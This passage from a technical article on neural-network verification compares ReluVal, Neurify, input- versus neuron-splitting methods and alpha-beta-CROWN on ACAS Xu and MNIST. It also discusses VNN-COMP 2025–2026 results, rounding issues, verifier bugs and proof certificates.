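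Yang and colleagues' own method took 255 seconds on property 2 for all 45 networks, but that figure makes the method look faster than it was. Properties 1 and 2 have the same inputs, so the method could reuse the output sets it had spent 31,312 seconds computing for property 1, whereas ReluVal started from scratch. On property 1, ReluVal was 67 times faster.

#### Settings, and two sources of confusion

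Yang and colleagues call ReluVal's performance inconsistent, partly because it depends on settings. One mode searches quickly for counterexamples but can miss them, and another is thorough but can be slow. Yang and colleagues followed the ReluVal team's advice and ran the quick mode first, then the thorough one where the quick mode found nothing. Another setting determines how many cuts the program makes before it looks for counterexamples, and its best value differs between networks. Yang's team kept the default values, so tuning them might give better times.

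They also tried to include ReluVal in a second comparison, on seven larger networks from other sources (500 to 3,822 ReLUs each, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network), but couldn't get it to run. They reported the problem to its developers, who had not solved it when the paper came out. These outside tests of ReluVal's speed therefore cover only the networks on which its developers had tuned it.

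The two Vanderbilt papers define SAT and UNSAT in opposite ways. In Yang and colleagues' tables, SAT means that a violation exists and UNSAT means that the network is safe. Yet both papers list 3 networks as SAT and 42 as UNSAT on property 3, so under Tran and colleagues' definition, 42 networks would violate the property. That definition must be a slip, because the three SAT networks are exactly the ones that the Reluplex and ReluVal papers exclude from properties 3 and 4.

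Yang and colleagues' table for property 2 contains another slip. It lists ReluVal as having proved network 1_5 safe, while every other method found a violation. A false proof would be a serious failure for a verifier that is supposed to be sound. But the entry is almost certainly a copying error, because the time beside it, 387.48 seconds, is the same as for network 1_8, and the paper's summary lists one more violation for ReluVal than the detailed table does.

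### False counterexamples from Reluplex

Reluplex gave some wrong answers. Wang and colleagues left networks 4_2 and 5_3 out of their property 2 tests because Reluplex had reported false counterexamples for them. They blame rounding errors, which ReluVal guards against by rounding its bounds outward. Yang and colleagues found another false counterexample on network 1_7. Property 2 is violated only if "clear of conflict" has the highest score, but for the input Reluplex gave, it scores about 0 and the other advisories score between 0.18 and 0.30.

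False counterexamples are fairly harmless, because anyone can expose them by running the network on the reported input. A false proof would be much worse, since there is no such quick check, but none of these papers reports one from Reluplex. False counterexamples do distort a speed comparison, because Reluplex stops as soon as it finds an apparent violation. This is a good reason to leave the two networks out of the comparison.

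But the footnote explaining the exclusion seems to contain a mistake of its own. According to the footnote, neither network has a real counterexample, yet all six methods in Yang and colleagues' comparison, including ReluVal, found a violation on 5_3. The two safe networks in the group are 4_2 and 3_3, so the footnote may name 5_3 where it should name 3_3. Whichever pair Wang and colleagues dropped, the exclusion helped ReluVal. In the Vanderbilt rerun, 4_2 and 5_3 accounted for three quarters of ReluVal's time on property 2, and 4_2 and 3_3 accounted for half.

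### Comparison with an adversarial attack

Wang and colleagues also compared ReluVal with the Carlini-Wagner attack, a well-known gradient-based attack whose starting inputs are called seeds. They used 40 cases in which they already knew that a network violates a property, and gave the attack between 10 and 50 random seeds for each:

| Seeds | Violations found by the attack | Violations found by ReluVal |
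|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| 20 | 10 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| 30 | 17 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| 40 | 21 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| 50 | 24 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

ReluVal was certain to get a perfect score, because the 40 cases were the ones in which it had found a violation. Only the attack's score is informative. With 50 seeds, the attack found nothing in 16 of these cases, so someone relying on it might have wrongly concluded that the network was safe.

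This doesn't show that ReluVal is the better way to look for violations. The attack was still finding more of them as the number of seeds reached 50, and it might have found most of the rest with a few hundred. Wang and colleagues don't report how long the attack took, but a few dozen seeds on a network of 300 ReLUs should take very little time, while ReluVal sometimes ran for hours. A sensible user would try the attack first and use a verifier if it failed.

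### Mapping the unsafe inputs

A single counterexample shows that a network is unsafe somewhere, but not how much of the input box is affected. Wang and colleagues therefore let ReluVal continue past the first counterexample on three extra properties. In S1, the distance to the intruder varies from 400 to 10,000 feet and the other four inputs are fixed, with both aircraft moving at 10 feet per second. Network 4_1 should advise a strong right turn.

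ReluVal cut the distance range into 262,144 pieces, each about a centimetre wide. It proved 163,915 of them safe, found a counterexample in nearly all of the others and left one undecided. The network always advises "strong right" up to 6,402.36 feet, and violations occur throughout the range from there to 10,000 feet. ReluVal shows only that each unsafe piece contains at least one violation, but the pieces are so small that this limitation hardly matters.

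The other two properties vary only the direction to the intruder. For one of them, ReluVal found two unsafe ranges with a safe range between them. Testing only a few points could easily have missed this pattern.

These maps are more useful to a designer than a single bad input because they show where the network's advice changes. However, they don't show whether the advice is dangerous. S1 counts anything other than "strong right" as a violation, even when two very slow aircraft are more than a mile apart and a milder advisory could be reasonable. The experiment was also easy, since only one input varied at a time and the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs was one or two points. With all five inputs free, ReluVal would have to trace a boundary in five-dimensional space.

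## Where does the method stop working, and what replaced it?

ReluVal works less well on networks with many inputs. Its paper includes a test on a network that classifies small grey images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection and has 784 inputs, one per pixel. An image counts as safe if the network's answer stays the same whenever each pixel's brightness, on a scale of 0 to 255, changes by no more than a set limit. ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images safe with a limit of 1, a change too small to notice, and 721 with a limit of 2. At higher limits, more and more runs timed out.

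The paper's introduction gives a less favorable figure, with guarantees for 39.4 percent of 5,000 images. These are probably the same 1,000 images tested at five different limits. If so, ReluVal proved 1,970 cases in all, 1,677 of them at limits 1 and 2. The three larger limits would then account for only 293, or about one in ten of the cases tested at those limits. This breakdown is an inference, but it fits the rise in timeouts. In their next paper, Wang and colleagues say that ReluVal always timed out on MNIST networks at limits of 5 or more.

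The method stops working mainly because there are too many inputs. If all inputs contribute equally to a neuron's range, halving the interval of one input narrows that range by 10 percent when there are five inputs, but by only 0.06 percent when there are 784. With 784 inputs, an undecided neuron therefore almost always stays undecided after a split. The number of boxes needed to shrink every input grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and concretization loosens the bounds further at each undecided neuron.

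### Neurify: sloping bounds and neuron splits

The same five authors addressed both problems later in 2018 with Neurify. Its first change replaces concretization. Take an undecided neuron whose formula, Eq, runs from a negative value l to a positive value u. Neurify bounds the neuron's output with two sloping lines:

- upper formula = u/(u − l) · (Eq − l)
- lower formula = u/(u − l) · Eq

The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph at l and u, and the lower line runs parallel to it through the corner at zero. Between l and u, both lines stay within −ul/(u − l) of the ReLU. If a neuron already has two different formulas, Neurify calculates l and u separately for each.

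For ReLU(x − y), with x and y both in [0, 1], l is −1 and u is 1. ReluVal's upper bound is the number 1, which is wrong by 1 wherever x is no larger than y. Neurify's upper bound is ½(x − y + 1), which is wrong by at most ½. It also still depends on x and y, and this helps in the next layer. For x − ReLU(x − y), whose true range is [0, 1], ReluVal got [−1, 1]. Neurify gets

- upper formula: x − ½(x − y) = ½(x + y), which is at most 1
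- lower formula: x − ½(x − y + 1) = ½(x + y) − ½, which is at least −½

The new range, [−½, 1], has half the excess width of the old one. But the sloping lines loosen some bounds. Neurify's lower bound for ReLU(x − y) itself is −½, while ReluVal's is the exact value, 0.

Rüdiger Ehlers had already used sloping bounds in 2017, but he found l and u with plain interval arithmetic, so l and u were too far apart. Wang and colleagues found that combining sloping bounds with symbolic intervals removed on average 59.64 percent more of the error than using symbolic intervals alone.

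The second change is that Neurify splits neurons instead of inputs:

1. Compute the sloping bounds and ask a linear solver whether they leave room for a violation. If they don't, the property holds.
2. If they do, the solver returns an input that might be a counterexample. Run the network on it, and stop if the violation is real.
3. Otherwise, choose the undecided neuron with the most influence on the output, and split the problem into a case where it is on and a case where it is off.
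4. Repeat for each case, with the neuron's state as an extra constraint.

Splitting on neurons brings back the case splits of Reluplex, but with much better bounds to rule cases out early. It also removes ReluVal's problem with properties that hold without any margin. ReluVal could never prove that ReLU(x) − ½ · ReLU(2x) is at most 0, because its cuts never fell exactly on x = 0. Neuron splits do fall exactly there, so the proof needs at most four cases. In general, no error remains once Neurify has split every undecided neuron. The number of cases can be impractically large, but it is finite and doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

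#### How much each change gained

Wang and colleagues state that Neurify was on average 20 times faster than ReluVal on ACAS Xu. The speedup in their results for the fifteen properties is somewhat smaller, with a mean of just under 16 and a median of about 10. The total time fell by a factor of 9. Neurify was slightly slower on property 12, which took ReluVal a tenth of a second.

They also tested the two changes separately on three MNIST networks, using 100 images and a limit of ten minutes per case. Adding the sloping bounds to ReluVal, while still splitting inputs, settled 15 percent more cases on average. Splitting neurons instead of inputs then settled up to 65 percent more. So on these networks the choice of what to split mattered more than the bounds. The experiment doesn't show whether this holds for ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs.

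On a larger MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, sloping bounds alone left 58 of 100 images undecided at a perturbation limit of 5, and splitting neurons reduced that to 12. At a limit of 25, splitting reduced the number of undecided images from 100 to 45, but Neurify proved none of the images safe. It settled the other 55 by finding counterexamples, which are more common and therefore easier to find when perturbations are large.

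Neurify also has limits. Wang and colleagues tested it on a self-driving network with 30,000 inputs and more than 10,000 ReLUs, using ten images and allowing an hour for each case. It proved five images safe for perturbations of up to 1, one for perturbations of up to 2 and none for perturbations of up to 5.

### Can better cuts rescue input splitting?

Other researchers kept splitting the input range as ReluVal does, but tried to choose the splits better. Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019) object in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* that ReluVal's influence score measures how strongly an input might affect the output, even though all the error comes from undecided neurons. The score also relies on an upper bound on the gradient, which the network may reach only in a tiny part of the input box, or nowhere.

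Their alternative estimates how each cut would affect the undecided neurons. They calculate each neuron's bounds with a linear program, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear formula under linear constraints. The solver also returns "shadow prices", which measure how much that value would change if one constraint moved slightly. Halving an input's range moves one side of the box, so the shadow prices can be used to estimate every neuron's new bounds. For each possible cut, the method adds up −l · u over the neurons that would remain undecided, where l and u are a neuron's estimated lower and upper bounds. It then makes the cut with the lowest total.

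The new rule corrects the mistake that ReluVal's rule makes on ReLU(5a) + ReLU(2b) − ReLU(b), with a in [1, 3] and b in [−1, 1]. ReluVal's rule would cut a. The undecided neurons are 2b, with a score of 2 × 2 = 4, and b, with a score of 1 × 1 = 1. Their total score stays at 5 if a is cut but falls to 0 if b is cut, so the new rule cuts b.

On the ten original ACAS Xu properties, the new rule was faster on eight, reducing run time by 8 to 64 percent. Both rules timed out on property 7 after three hours, and the new one was about a fifth slower on property 8. On property 2, the new rule left two networks unsettled, while the old one left four. Rubies-Royo and colleagues tested both rules in their own Python program, without parallel processing, so these figures compare ways of choosing a cut and don't measure the speed of the ReluVal program itself. The gains are useful but modest, and they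 don't remove the exponential growth that Liu and colleagues noted for MaxSens in their survey, because even a well-chosen cut narrows only one input.

### From Neurify to alpha-beta-CROWN

Neurify called a linear solver for every case, which is slow on large networks. In 2021, Shiqi Wang, Suman Jana and others introduced Beta-CROWN, which builds the split constraints into the calculation of the bounds.

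The idea is an old one from optimization. Suppose x and y lie in [0, 1], and we are in the case where the neuron x − y is off, so x − y ≤ 0. We want an upper bound on 2x − y. Over the whole box the largest value is 2, at x = 1 and y = 0, but that point breaks the constraint. Now subtract β(x − y) for some β of zero or more. Wherever the constraint holds, we are subtracting something negative or zero, so the result is at least as large as 2x − y, and its maximum over the box is still a valid bound. With β = 1 the formula becomes

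2x − y − (x − y) = x

which is at most 1, the exact answer. Every non-negative β gives a correct bound, so a program can adjust the value step by step without any risk to the proof. The "alpha" part adjusts the slopes of the lower lines in a similar way, where Neurify fixed them by formula. Both steps consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which suit graphics processors (GPUs).

The verifier that combines them, alpha-beta-CROWN, won the latest annual competition for such tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools from eleven teams. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) counted eight teams the year before. In 2026 alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with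 138 million parameters. It still ran out of time, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, on about 5 percent of 60,000 problems about image classifiers trained to be robust.

#### ACAS Xu in 2026

The competition still includes ACAS Xu, with properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. That makes 186 problems, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Three tools solved all of them with identical results. The property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47.

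| Tool | What it splits | Problems settled, of 186 |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | neurons; its entry doesn't mention inputs | 186 |
| Vibecheck | not specified | 186 |
| PyRAT | inputs on small problems, neurons on large ones | 186 |
| CORA | inputs and neurons together | 184 |
| SuperSimple | nothing | 92 |
| Agate | inputs | 85 |

Input splitting is still used on networks with few inputs, where ReluVal was strongest. PyRAT, which came third overall, took less than three seconds on property 1 for each of the 45 networks. On property 2, PyRAT took about 42 seconds in total for the three networks that took ReluVal 27,532 seconds in the Vanderbilt rerun. PyRAT had a GPU and ReluVal had an ordinary desktop processor, so better hardware explains part of the difference.

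The two weakest tools in the table, SuperSimple and Agate, show how much the other techniques contribute. SuperSimple runs an adversarial attack and then computes sloping bounds once, without splitting, which solves half of the problems. Agate resembles ReluVal without symbolic intervals. It splits inputs and uses plain interval arithmetic on a GPU, and it proved property 1 for only three of the 45 networks. A bug also spoiled its counterexamples, so all 85 of its successes are proofs.

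The competition's list of verdicts, which follows the order of the properties, also shows that property 7 is violated. The ReluVal paper left this unclear. The violation accounts for the last of the 37 that Neurify found. ReluVal took two and a half hours to settle the property, while alpha-beta-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds.

Without strong bounds and fast hardware, neuron splitting does less well on these networks. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, which neuron to split next. With an hour per problem on a single processor, the learned rule left 23 of 170 problems from properties 1 to 4 unsolved, and the best of Marabou's fixed rules left 25. The tools and machines differ too much for these results to show how input and neuron splitting would compare on equal terms.

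### What a correct proof leaves out

A proof is only as useful as the property it proves. For the self-driving network, Wang and colleagues counted an output as safe if the steering angle stayed within 30 degrees of the original, so a car that suddenly steered 29 degrees off course would still count as safe. Conversely, most of the turn-advisory networks violate ACAS Xu property 2, but the Reluplex team judged this acceptable.

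The properties also cover only single decisions, so none of ReluVal's proofs rules out the simulated near mid-air collision in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

A verifier for single decisions can sometimes prove that a system will stay safe over time. This requires a set of safe states where every step from inside the set ends inside it, so a system that starts there never reaches an unsafe state. Ladner and colleagues include twelve problems of this type, for control tasks with two to six state variables, where the network incorporates a model of how the system moves. Three tools settled all twelve, and the claim was false in six. For the ACAS Xu prototype, no such proof can cover the encounter that led to the simulated near-collision. Any proof for other encounters would apply to a model of the aircraft's motion, which may not match the real aircraft.

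#### Rounding in the deployed network

Outward rounding is meant to keep the network's exact mathematical output within ReluVal's bounds, but an aircraft's computer would only approximate that output in floating-point arithmetic, and its result can vary slightly with the hardware and the order of the additions. If a property holds by a very small margin, the network running on the aircraft might violate it even if the proof is correct.

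The competition has faced the same problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to lie exactly within the allowed range and recomputed every output with one fixed version of the software. They still gave credit for a counterexample whose output missed a violation by up to 0.0001, but didn't let it overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on borderline cases still depends on the chosen software. It is safer for a designer to prove a slightly stricter property than the one that matters, so that rounding can't use up the margin.

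#### Bugs in the verifier

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58 and alpha-beta-CROWN one. Vibecheck gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

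A tool can avoid penalties without being sound, however, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance and deduct points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples the network's outputs and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation, a method its own developer calls unsound. It reported 115 such "proofs" on ACAS Xu and received no penalty. Some newer benchmarks therefore include hidden counterexamples or problems with known answers.

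A more direct remedy is for the verifier to output a certificate that a much simpler program can check. In the example with x − y ≤ 0, suppose that 2x − y ≥ 1.5. Adding twice the inequality y − x ≥ 0 gives y ≥ 1.5, which contradicts y ≤ 1. The certificate is the list of multipliers used on the inequalities, and checking it takes only multiplication and addition. A full proof needs one such list for every case that the verifier ruled out.

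In 2022 Omri Isac and three co-authors extended Marabou to produce certificates, and obtained them for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu benchmarks. The total of 180 suggests that these were properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. If so, the 2026 verdicts imply that the property holds in 135 benchmarks, and the certificates covered about five in six of those. The other 45 would have counterexamples and need no certificate.

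ReluVal's final list of boxes could serve as a certificate for its proof, because an independent program could recompute the bounds for each box and check that the boxes together cover the whole input range. This would take about as much computation as bounding the final boxes did originally, but would require no search. The competition doesn't yet require certificates for proofs, which Ladner and colleagues describe as a longer-term goal.
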